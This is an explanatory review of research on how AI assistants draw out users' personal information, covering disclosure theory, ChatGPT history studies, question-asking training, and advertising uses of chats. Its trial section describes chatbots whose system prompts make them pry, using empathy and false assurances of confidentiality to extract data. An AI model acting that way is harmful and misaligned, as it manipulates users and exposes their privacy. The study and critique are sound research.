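# How Conversational AI Draws Out Sensitive Personal Information, and Whether Users Consent

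## Key terms, and how much people tell assistants

Conversational AI assistants are programs that use large language models to answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, and Replika is a companion app that its maker markets as a friend or partner. People use these systems to draft letters, look things up and get advice, and in doing so they reveal a good deal about their health, money, families and worries. Psychologists call telling someone about oneself self-disclosure, or disclosure, and they studied it between people for decades before people could disclose things to a machine. Disclosure to an assistant raises legal and ethical questions because a company receives every message and the assistant's behavior can affect how much the user reveals.

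### Four ways an assistant comes to hold a fact

Suppose a man asks an assistant how to stop waking at three in the morning, and mentions that it has gone on since his divorce. The assistant suggests a fixed bedtime and a darker room, then asks when he usually goes to bed. He says around one. Without asking another question, the assistant offers some sympathy about the months after a separation and adds that plenty of people find their own ways to switch off in the evening. He replies that he drinks most of a bottle of wine every night to switch off, and that nobody knows.

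The provider, meaning the company that runs the assistant and receives the conversation, now holds several facts about him. He volunteered the divorce and gave his bedtime in answer to a direct question. He mentioned the wine after a kind remark that implicitly invited him to say more. Software that processes the transcript could also infer things he never wrote, such as that he lives alone or is dependent on alcohol. People could act on these inferences even if they were wrong.

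*Elicitation* is conduct by an assistant, whether direct questions or indirect prompting, that leads a user to disclose information. Often this is just good service. Alcohol disturbs sleep, and a doctor would have asked about it sooner. *Extraction* is the narrower practice of eliciting information that is not necessary for the task and that the user would otherwise have withheld. The wine doesn't qualify, even though he had kept it from everyone else, because it is necessary for advice about sleep. A further question about whether the drinking had ended his marriage probably would qualify. Extraction is hard to measure because a transcript shows what the user wrote, but not whether the user would otherwise have withheld it.

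Inference is easier to check if researchers know the true answer. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Each person also gave their age, gender and country in a survey, so the researchers could check inferences against these answers.

### What counts as sensitive, and who receives it

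The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name or salary. It gives stronger protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health, ethnic origin, political and religious beliefs, and sexual orientation. *Sensitive information* in the everyday sense is broader and covers anything whose exposure can do particular harm. Debt, for example, is not a special category, but many people would mind a stranger reading about their overdraft more than about their flu jab, which counts as health data.

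A disclosure can also concern someone who is not in the conversation. According to *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), Australian hospitals banned ChatGPT after medical staff at several of them entered patients' data into it, without their consent, to write clinical reports.

People other than the user may see a conversation with a chatbot. *Chat First, Worry Later* describes how OpenAI stores conversations, uses them to train its models and may have people review prompts for breaches of its rules. ChatGPT also keeps a memory of details it rates as useful for future conversations, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). A third party that builds a custom chatbot on a provider's model writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the user usually cannot see) and may also receive the conversation. A court can order a company to hand over stored chats, much as it can with emails.

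Advertisers may also receive what people tell a chatbot. *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo, 2024) applies to chatbots a list of privacy harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove drew up in 2006. The list includes sharing personal data for advertising. It also includes *interrogation*, which is unwanted questioning that a person may feel pressed to answer, and *secondary use*, which is using information for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting it. Gumusel and colleagues treat training better models as the primary purpose of a chatbot's data collection, and selling or sharing the data as secondary. A user would probably consider training secondary too, because someone who asks about sleep wants an answer about sleep. Users can see few of these recipients while typing, which matters for whether telling an assistant something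 amounts to consent.

### Breadth and depth

Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, is the best-known account of how disclosure grows between people. They described disclosure along two dimensions. *Breadth* is the range of subjects a person talks about, such as work, family or money. *Depth* is how private the disclosures are within a subject. The theory is usually pictured as an onion, with acquaintances seeing the outer layers and a few intimates getting near the core. Disclosure can be broad without being deep, as when a colleague hears about every part of someone's week but learns nothing embarrassing, or deep without being broad, as when a support group knows one painful subject thoroughly and nothing else.

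According to this theory, people reveal more personal things step by step, weighing the possible benefits and drawbacks of each step. When one person confides something, the other tends to confide something comparable. Disclosure becomes more personal quickly at first and more slowly later, and this can reverse if the relationship deteriorates.

An assistant doesn't fit this process well, because it has no private life to share in return and will not gossip about the user at work. An exception to the theory, the "stranger on the train", may be a better comparison. People sometimes tell a stranger what they keep from their friends, because they expect never to meet again and the stranger's opinion won't affect them. The man with the wine may well feel that way about a chat window, but a chat service, unlike the stranger, can keep a transcript of what he says.

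The distinction also helps readers interpret the evidence, because researchers can count topics far more easily than they can measure how private a remark is.

### What 300 people's ChatGPT histories contain

The most detailed evidence on what people type over months and years comes from Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain, who each used the GDPR's right of access to get their conversation history from OpenAI and then donated it. Their analysis of the resulting collection, InVivoGPT, covers nearly 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025, or about 756,000 turns (a turn is one user message and its reply). Most of the messages in InVivoGPT were written before the researchers began asking for them, whereas earlier collections such as WildChat came from people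 who knew in advance that others would see their chats.

There were too many conversations to read by hand, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled them. To find personal data, it received only the users' messages, and it marked both ordinary personal data and the GDPR's special categories. It found personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. The most frequent types were locations (12.9%), information about family or friends (12.8%), health (11.7%), business or project information (11.5%) and personal views and feelings (10.7%). Finances, relationships and mental health came up less often.

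Karnam and colleagues describe those last percentages as shares of conversation turns, but they are probably shares of only the turns that contain personal data. The five percentages add up to almost 60%, and only 22% of turns contain any personal data. If the base were all turns, the average turn with personal data would have to contain about 2.7 of these five types, before counting any of the rarer ones. Some messages do, but it is hard to believe that the average one does. If the base is turns with personal data, health information appears in about 2.6% of all turns, or one in forty, rather than more than one in nine. The paper's wording leaves the base unclear, so the order of the types is safer to quote than the numbers.

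GPT-4o also sorted each turn by the role the user seemed to give ChatGPT: an advisor with expertise (47.6% of turns), a subordinate that carries out tasks (38.1%), or a companion on roughly equal terms (14.2%). Disclosure varied a lot with the setting, and the table gives the rates Karnam and colleagues found. Some are shares of turns and others are shares of conversations. The two are not comparable, because a long conversation has many chances to contain a disclosure.

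| Setting | Unit | Share with personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Companion role | Turns | Over 35% |
| Advisor or task role | Turns | 18–20% |
| ChatGPT's wording human-like | Turns | 26% |
| ChatGPT's wording not human-like | Turns | 20% |
| Topic: mental health | Conversations | Over 50% |
| Topic: health | Conversations | 51% |
| Topic: job search or email drafting | Conversations | Over 50% |
| User followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions | Conversations | About 60% |
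| User followed none of the suggestions made | Conversations | About 40% |

Job searches and emails rank alongside mental health, which shows that personal data isn't always intimate. A CV is full of personal data, for example, yet people routinely send theirs to strangers. The high rate for the companion role looks more like confiding, since mental health accounts for about 24% of companion use. But roleplay accounts for another 43%, and a labelling model could easily mistake a character's invented illness for the user's own.

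**Human-like wording.** The researchers counted a reply as human-like if it used first-person pronouns, expressed an inner state ("I am glad") or tried to build a relationship with the user, for example by saying sorry for what the user was going through. This wording rose from about 30% of ChatGPT's messages to around 60% by the end of the period, with most of the increase after mid-2024. The rate at which users addressed ChatGPT like a person stayed between 20% and 30%. The measure is loose, because two thirds of the human-like replies qualified through claims to personhood such as "I", and only 9% contained relationship-building.

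The gap between 26% and 20% in the table is weak evidence about cause. If the researchers compared the user's message with the reply in the same turn, as their definition suggests, the human-like reply came after the disclosure and may have been a response to it, as when ChatGPT offers condolences to someone who mentions a bereavement.

**Closing questions and suggestions.** Karnam and colleagues also tracked, in conversations of more than one turn, whether users went along when ChatGPT ended a reply with a follow-up question or a request for more information. Users did so in 18.3% of turns and did not in 24.6%; the other 57.1% had no such prompt. Users therefore followed about 43% of the prompts. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one rose from about 11% before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% afterwards. This share was highest for companion conversations,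 at 42.3%, compared with 34.4% for the task role and 25.3% for the advisor role.

This is the closest the study comes to observing elicitation, and conversations in which users followed did contain more personal data. That is partly because a user who supplies information ChatGPT requested counts as following, so anyone who answers a personal question is automatically counted as both following and disclosing personal data. Longer conversations also give users more chances to do both. The counts do not separate a question about the user's symptoms from an offer to turn the answer into a table. Nobody can tell from these figures alone how much of the personal data users would have volunteered anyway.

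**Changes over time.** The share of participants who disclosed something personal rose from 60% to 70% early in the period to more than 90% later. An index of how many different types of personal data each participant revealed rose from about 1.2 in 2023 to 1.8. The share who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month grew from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025, although companion turns made up only 9.1% of the average participant's total, up from 5.7%. Conversations about health were 33% more common under GPT-4o than under the older GPT-3.5, and those about mental health were 19% more common.

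In Altman and Taylor's terms, this is mostly growth in breadth. Karnam and colleagues suggest that it points to deepening trust. That may be true, but people who send more messages are more likely to reveal something in at least one of them, even if no single message is more revealing than before. ChatGPT also changed, for instance by gaining a more natural voice mode, and users treated it as a companion in 35.2% of spoken turns, compared with 13.7% of other turns. The trend therefore reflects both changes to ChatGPT and users' growing familiarity with it.

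The sample limits how far these numbers can be trusted. The 300 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of these, 61% were men, and all had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so casual users are missing. They also agreed to share their private chats for five dollars. People who guard their privacy would presumably refuse, as would people with something to hide, and it is hard to say which absence affects the numbers more.

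The accuracy of the labels is a bigger concern. When the researchers labelled 262 turns by hand, they found that GPT-4o's labels were right 79% of the time for personal data, 72% for roles and 75% for whether users followed a prompt. The error rate for personal data is therefore about as high as the 22% rate being measured, and the true rate could be quite different unless misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. Comparisons between settings are more reliable if the errors are spread evenly across them, but the roleplay problem gives some reason to doubt that they are.

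### Interviews and surveys

Interviews can show how people come to confide in a program they opened for something else, which counts like these cannot. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 of them. Most of the 15 ChatGPT users interviewed had come for practical help. About a third had ended up using it as a confidant or counsellor, often after an upheaval. One man began with medical questions when his son turned out to have a chronic condition, and later used ChatGPT for emotional support too. Another had moved to a new city and knew nobody there.

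In that study's survey, Replika and ChatGPT users trusted their system's competence about equally, but Replika users scored well above ChatGPT users (5.74 against 4.03) on emotional trust. The emotional trust scale included the statement that the user would admit their worst mistakes to the system. The respondents were heavy users who had volunteered to talk about the subject, so these figures do not generalize to the public.

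In 2026 the polling company Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to do so.

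Even a question about which phone to buy would count as asking for advice, and the figures for narrower uses are lower. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots in late 2025 but only 12% used them for emotional support or advice, while a survey by the Rithm Project put personal and relational use at 18%. Part of the gap may come from geography, because Gallup found the least interest in AI in the United States, Canada and Britain. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have a significant emotional or social involvement with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

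Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, ran the survey that comes closest to measuring disclosure, in 11 countries. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reported that more than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed had an AI companion. Most of those who had one said they found it harder to open up to some friends or family members than to their companion.

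## Why an assistant asks personal questions

An assistant most commonly asks a personal question because the request leaves out something relevant. If a man says only that he wakes at three every morning, the assistant can suggest a darker room, but it can't account for his drinking unless he mentions it or it asks. Training can also make a model more inclined to ask, a system prompt can instruct it to, and the company that runs it may profit from longer conversations or more detailed user profiles. The user can't tell from the wording of a question which of these reasons led to it.

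### The case for asking

A missing fact does the most obvious harm in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control group, to use whatever they would normally use at home. Participants played the patient in scenarios that doctors had written, then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

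In this trial, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, with no user involved. Participants who talked to the same models named one in their own final answers at most 34.5% of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to train assistants to ask more questions, cites the two percentages as the fall in diagnostic accuracy when users leave out symptoms. That is only partly right, because the lower figure measures the participants' answers rather than the models'.

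The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. So about 26 points of the 60-point drop in accuracy occurred because the models didn't mention a relevant condition, and the other 34 because participants left a correct suggestion out of their answers. Asking better questions could help the models recover some of the 26 points, but not all of them, since they also misread some messages.

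Participants still often left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In nine of those 16, the user never added any more symptoms. They point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. The participants were role-playing, so they had little reason to feel embarrassed. A real patient may not mention drinking because it seems irrelevant or because they are ashamed of it. A question about drinking only informs a patient who thought it was irrelevant, but it puts pressure on one who is ashamed.

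### How often models ask

Zhang and colleagues built a test, VagueBench, to measure whether models ask clarifying questions when a request is incomplete. They began with over 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930 that a model could answer without asking for more information. They then used a language model to rewrite each one with information missing. In the "intent-vague" version, the goal is unclear but the details remain, as in "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The "fully vague" version keeps little more than the topic, as in "Help me work on this article".

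The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each asked a question before answering in at most 10.8% of the fully vague cases and 8.8% of the intent-vague ones, and larger models were not consistently better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model replies, which they say rewards direct answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training one model with such rewards and another without.

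Users may see questions more often than the low figure suggests, because the test counted a reply as an answer if it answered in full and then ended with a question. Such closing questions were common in the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues studied. The vague requests are also artificial, and somebody who types "Palo Alto Japanese food" may be happy with a list of restaurants. Two human judges thought that at least 96% of a sample of the vague requests called for a question, but they could also see the complete version of each request, which made the missing details easy to notice.

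### Training a model to ask

The training method in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* is DialogGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well.

1. **Hidden information units.** A language model splits each complete request into goals and details, with an average of 1.36 goals and 4.63 details. In one example the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, at about $120 a head and ideally with a private room, but types only "Palo Alto Japanese food". The hidden units are the wish for a recommendation, the area, the occasion, the budget and the private room.
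2. **A simulated user.** Another language model plays the person and holds the complete request. It reveals a unit only if a question matches it, and gives up two at once if the question covers both. It never volunteers anything. To any other question it replies with something like "you decide for me".
3. **Candidate questions.** At each point in the conversation, a strong model that can see the hidden units proposes several questions. The simulated user answers each of them, and the process continues from there, which produces a map of possible conversations.
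4. **Scoring.** Each question earns an immediate reward for the units it obtains. It also earns a lookahead value, which is the average quality of the final answers that can follow from it, minus a charge for each further turn.
5. **Comparison.** The model in training learns to prefer the questions that scored better than others at the same point. A question that obtains nothing scores below average, because it wastes a turn.

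Zhang and colleagues measure the result with an *information acquisition rate*, the number of hidden units the assistant obtains divided by the number of turns it uses to ask. If an assistant learns the area from one question and the occasion and budget from a second, its rate is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5.

Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, originally asked questions in about 2% of vague cases. After further training, it asked in 88.4% of intent-vague cases and 91.2% of fully vague ones, with acquisition rates of 0.76 and 0.87. It asked in only 5.2% of cases where the request was already complete, so it had not simply learned to ask every time. Its final answers also matched users' original needs much better. In one test conversation about comparing drugs, it asked about the symptom and who the medicine was for before recommending anything, which are health questions a pharmacist would also ask.

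Zhang and colleagues accept that their gains are probably an upper bound, because a real user might refuse to answer or resent the question, and the simulated user does neither.

### What the reward counts

The immediate reward has a simple form:

$$R = \alpha \min(n, \delta)$$

*n* is the number of new units a question obtains, δ is the maximum number that can count, and α sets the weight of each unit. The cap stops one very productive question from dominating the comparison. The result also depends on what counts as a unit.

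Suppose, for the man who cannot sleep, that α is 1 and the cap is 3. One possible question would draw out his bedtime and how much coffee he drinks in the afternoon, both needed to advise him. Another would draw out his bedtime and the reason his marriage ended, which is sensitive and not needed. If every fact counts, both questions earn 2, so the scoring favors neither. If only needed facts count, the coffee question still earns 2, but the marriage question earns 1.

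The table adds two more questions and a penalty of 0.5 for each sensitive fact. This penalty is illustrative and is not part of DialogGRPO.

| What the question obtains | Every fact counts | Only needed facts count | Only needed facts count, with a cost for sensitive facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime and coffee | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bedtime and why the marriage ended | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bedtime alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
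| Bedtime and evening drinking | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Counting only needed facts removes the reward for prying but doesn't discourage it. The marriage question scores the same as asking about bedtime alone, so a model could add the intrusive part without lowering its score. The penalty for asking about sensitive facts makes the marriage question score lower. But it also applies to the drinking question, and if the penalty is above 1, the model scores higher by leaving out drinking, even though the task needs that fact. A designer would probably want to penalize only requests for sensitive facts that the task does not need, which means somebody has to decide what the task needs.

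DialogGRPO counts only units from the original complete request. A language model was instructed to read the request and list the units the task required, but nobody checked whether the answer would get worse without each one. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say this limits credit to information "causally required for the final answer". If the man's original message had mentioned his divorce, the divorce might have become a unit. Such cases should be rare, because the researchers also filtered out requests that exposed private information. The filter protects the people who wrote those requests, but it gives the model being trained little practice at telling necessary sensitive questions from unnecessary ones.

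Zhang and colleagues warn that the technique is "inherently dual-use" and that someone could steer it towards asking for personal information the task does not need. This would take only a small change, since a developer who added income or relationship status to the list of units would train the model to find out those details. The researchers recommend that companies restrict and audit what their assistants ask.

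### Instructions to ask

A system prompt can make a model ask more questions without extra training. In the same study, a one-sentence instruction allowed Qwen3.5-27B to ask the user questions, one at a time, when it judged them necessary. The share of fully vague requests that led to a question rose from 2.0% to 47.2%, but the share also rose from 1.6% to 42.8% for complete requests, where the model had nothing to find out.

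Whoever deploys an assistant can be much more specific about what to ask for. A trial with 502 people, described in the next section, tested chatbots whose system prompts told them to seek personal information. Ordinary businesses have reasons to write milder versions of these prompts. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A person who clicks an advertisement in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* had earlier described an apparent early version that answers questions, recommends products and captures leads. Capturing a lead means getting a likely customer's details, so an agent with that job would have to ask for some, even if the person only wanted to know about a product.

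### What providers do with the answers

Companies can use a conversation to personalise what the user sees, to train models and to choose advertisements. Two large providers have described the advertising use in some detail.

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its AI features to personalise content and advertisements on its platforms in most regions. Somebody who chats with Meta AI about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers prompts, the replies to them, requested actions and feedback, as well as what other people tell the AI about a user. In November 2026, a working group of Japan's communications ministry reported that Meta was using adults' exchanges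 with Meta AI for advertising, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) in *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* ("Conversations with Meta AI used for advertising").

In June 2026 Meta said it would use people's activity on other businesses' websites and apps to personalise its AI's replies, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*. Users can turn off the personalisation, but Meta still collects the data.

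OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. The company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's responses to earlier advertisements, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that, by 21 October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the service covered 89 countries. Advertisers can write descriptions of the conversations where their products may be relevant, which OpenAI's guide for advertisers calls "context hints".

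Users have some control over advertisements in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's question-and-answer page *Ads in ChatGPT*, they can switch off personalisation, but the current conversation still determines which advertisements appear. They can avoid advertisements by paying for a plan without them or by accepting lower limits on the free plan. OpenAI gives advertisers totals such as views and clicks, but not users' chats or memories.

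Meta and OpenAI have different advertising rules for sensitive subjects. Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people advertisements. This list closely follows the GDPR's special categories and leaves out debt, divorce and loneliness. OpenAI says advertisements are not eligible to appear near sensitive topics, including health, mental health and politics. Past chats and memory can still influence advertisements when personalisation is on, so this placement rule alone would not stop a remark about illness from affecting an advertisement next to a later chat about recipes.

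Like OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and Gemini say they store conversations and also use them to train their models, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), though users can change settings to limit some of this. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told ABC News that outsiders know very little about what the companies remove from conversations before training. A conversation in which the user explains a problem fully is presumably more useful for training than one that breaks off early, but the companies have not documented whether it is.

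### Incentives and motives

Public statements by Meta and OpenAI show the financial incentive. In May 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta AI would eventually earn money through advertisements or subscriptions (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that the company's advertising had reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion. OpenAI told marketers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals and explain their priorities and constraints, and that its advertising system uses this context.

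Goals and constraints are also the information that VagueBench hides and that DialogGRPO trains a model to find out. Knowing that a user's budget is $120 a head helps an assistant recommend a restaurant, and it would help an advertising system choose one to promote. Nobody can tell which purpose the question "How much would you like to spend?" serves, and it may well serve both.

We can only infer whether any provider makes its assistant ask more questions because of this revenue. A critic told Fortune that advertising "probably" adds to Meta's incentive to keep people chatting. That is a reasonable suspicion about a company that sells advertisements, but an incentive doesn't show that Meta has changed how its assistant talks. OpenAI says, "We don't optimize for time spent." Even if that is true, it addresses only part of the concern, because a short conversation that reveals a budget and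 a moving date may be worth more to an advertiser than a long one about philosophy.

OpenAI also uses one language model to read the chat and nominate advertisements and a separate system to write the replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This makes it unlikely that an advertiser could get ChatGPT to ask a particular question in an ordinary chat. Advertising could still influence the assistant more slowly. A company could test two versions of its assistant, find that the more inquisitive one brings in more advertising money, and keep it, without ever connecting the two systems. An internal experiment, a reward definition or a system prompt would be good evidence of this, but none of the public statements above contains one.

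The timing also suggests that advertising is not the whole explanation. Users followed ChatGPT's closing questions and suggestions much more often after May 2024, nearly two years before the first advertisement appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI may have wanted more engaging conversations for other commercial reasons, such as selling subscriptions, or users may have found the suggestions more useful.

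## How warmth and reciprocity raise disclosure

The man who could not sleep revealed his drinking after a kind remark, not a question. Psychologists would explain this partly by *reciprocity*, the tendency to respond to someone's disclosure or kindness by disclosing something oneself. Experiments have found that people reciprocate with machines too. But in a large trial with language models, chatbots that simply asked for personal information obtained more of it than chatbots that also offered sympathy, although people lied less to the sympathetic ones.

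### How one disclosure leads to another

In Altman and Taylor's account, when one person confides something personal, the other tends to confide something comparable. This may happen because the first disclosure shows how personal the conversation can become. It may also create a sense of obligation, because giving nothing back can seem cold. If the first person then responds kindly, the next disclosure seems less risky.

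An assistant can encourage users to disclose more by claiming an experience it never had ("I've felt that too") or by responding with sympathy and acceptance without saying anything about itself. Researchers often call both "reciprocity", but their effects may differ. A user who finds an assistant's claim to personal experience absurd may still enjoy having a patient listener.

Moon's *Intimate Exchanges* (2000) examined what affects whether people reveal intimate information to a computer, long before language models could hold a conversation. The first experiment identified two factors, reciprocity and the sequence of the exchange. The second found evidence that an intimate exchange can change how consumers behave in later interactions. The study appeared in a consumer research journal and discussed the implications for marketing, so commercial interest in the effect dates back at least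 to then.

Confiding in a machine may also be rewarding. In a 2018 experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner with 98 participants, people who thought they were confiding in a chatbot benefited as much emotionally and psychologically as those who thought they were confiding in a person. According to a discussion of the experiment in *Replika in the Metaverse*, talking about feelings rather than facts was key to the psychological benefits. The experiment measured how people felt after disclosing, not what made them disclose, but people who feel better after confiding have a reason to do it again.

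Lee, Yamashita and colleagues (2020) found that when a chatbot talked about itself, users disclosed more in return. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites this result but adds that the benefits depend on whether the chatbot's disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the findings on machine self-disclosure as mixed and mentions a chatbot whose deep disclosures failed to create intimacy.

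Park, Park and Seo, in *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, compared two chatbots that asked students the same questions about stress. The only difference was that one shared worries of its own before asking. Students who talked to that one named the causes of their stress more concretely. Stress scores based on their conversations also came within one point of a standard questionnaire more often (0.94 against 0.86). The comparison isolates the effect of the chatbot's self-disclosure well, but the students expected to discuss stress, so the result concerns how fully people answer rather than whether they reveal something they meant to keep back.

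### A trial of four strategies

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot designed to obtain personal information can do so. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of four strategies with one of three open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and the much larger Llama 3 70B. Each chatbot had 40 to 45 users.

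The strategies differed only in the system prompt:

- **Benign.** The chatbot made conversation and had no instruction to ask for personal information.
- **Direct.** It asked openly for personal information in every exchange.
- **Benefit first.** It answered the user's request and then asked.
- **Reciprocal.** It also answered and then asked, but added empathy, short stories about other people's experiences, validation of the user's feelings and assurances of confidentiality.

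The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, paid them $4 for about 20 minutes and told them only that the study was about their experience of a chatbot. Participants could talk about whatever they liked. They then answered questions about trust, privacy and their own honesty. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

Zhan and colleagues counted the disclosures using a language model built to extract facts from text. It searched each conversation for 103 categories of information, from names to credit card numbers. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

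The direct and benefit-first chatbots obtained the most items, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbots obtained significantly fewer than either, but far more than the benign ones, most of which obtained almost nothing. The researchers had predicted that the benefit-first strategy would collect the most. It may have tied with the direct strategy because the direct chatbots often behaved similarly. About 54% of the time, they answered the user's request before asking for anything, without being instructed to.

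Age, hobbies and country were the most common disclosures, followed by gender, nationality and job title. People revealed health conditions or income less often. The totals therefore mostly measure breadth, in Altman and Taylor's sense, and count a hobby the same as an illness.

Participants felt that the direct and benefit-first chatbots asked for too much and that their questions were less relevant and less justified. They also saw more privacy risk in these chatbots. Of the three kinds of chatbot that sought information, participants saw the least risk in the reciprocal ones. They trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones, and saw no significant difference in how relevant or justified their questions were. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect medium-sized effects, so they might have missed a small difference in trust.

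The larger Llama model also obtained significantly more information than the two small models, though participants saw them in almost the same way. It was better at picking up on what people said. When one participant claimed, perhaps untruthfully, to enjoy dancing with squirrels, it joked about this, offered some facts about squirrels and asked who else lived in the home. The small models tended to acknowledge answers generically and move to the next question.

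### Who lied, and to which chatbot

The researchers checked some of what participants told the chatbots against facts Prolific already held, such as age and country. They sampled 70 people who admitted giving false information and 70 who said they had been truthful. In the first group, 41 had disclosed something checkable, and 40 of them had given details that did not match Prolific's records. In the second group, 20 had disclosed something checkable, and the details matched for 17.

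| Strategy | Personal information obtained | Share of the 40 verified fakers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Most (level with benefit first) | 40% (16 people) |
| Benefit first | Most (level with direct) | 42.5% (17 people) |
| Reciprocal | Less, but far more than benign | 10% (4 people) |
| Benign | Close to none | 7.5% (3 people) |

These percentages are shares of all the fakers, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that 40% of the people who used a direct chatbot lied to it. The benign chatbots rarely asked for anything a person might want to lie about, but the reciprocal chatbots asked for such information about as often as the direct and benefit-first ones. Only four fakers had used a reciprocal chatbot, compared with 16 or 17 for each of those other two types. This is good evidence that people were more honest with the reciprocal chatbots, though it comes from a small group whose answers the researchers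 could check.

When Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective, they mean that it obtained a good deal of mostly truthful information while users felt safe. Someone who wanted to exploit the information might well prefer this to a longer list with many false details. Suppose a direct chatbot collects ten details, four of them false, and a reciprocal one collects seven, one of them false. Both have six true details, but the reciprocal chatbot's user is more likely to come back. The trial did not report how many true details each strategy obtained, so it is unknown whether the real numbers follow this pattern.

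The paper's wording encourages a stronger reading. Its abstract calls social strategies the most effective without mentioning that they obtained fewer items, and its limitations section states that the reciprocal chatbots obtained "less but more truthful data". The Euronews article *'Malicious' AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information* (Desmarais, 2025) said that the empathetic chatbots extracted the most information, the opposite of what the trial found.

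### The web form and the figure of 12.5

Websites increasingly replace forms with chatbots to get more information from people, according to Adam and Benlian in *From web forms to chatbots*. To compare the two, Zhan and colleagues recruited 50 more people and offered them an optional form before a promised conversation with a chatbot. The form listed 14 details, such as age, income and religion, and had a box for anything else that might help personalise the conversation.

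Only 12 of the 50 people (24%) gave any information on the form. Three filled in every field, and all three gave false details. In the two comparison groups from the main trial, which used the large Llama model, 97.5% (benefit first) and 93% (reciprocal) disclosed something. People also told the chatbots more personal things. They wrote remarks such as "I like country music" in the form's open box, whereas one person who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice went on to explain that her mother opposed the marriage.

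The difference is large, but the comparison exaggerates it in several ways. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the form, and they compared it with the two chatbot groups that had disclosed the most. The form opened with a button for continuing without giving any data, which the chatbots lacked. People also filled in the form before they had received anything. The chatbots had many chances over a whole conversation to obtain personal information, and a single fact was enough to count. A better test would put the same optional questions, with the same button, in the middle of a conversation.

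The paper's summary also mixes two measures when it says that 6% of people responded to every request on the form, against over 80% with the chatbots. The appendix shows that the chatbot figures (84% and 88%) are the average share of questions people answered, rather than the share of people who answered every question.

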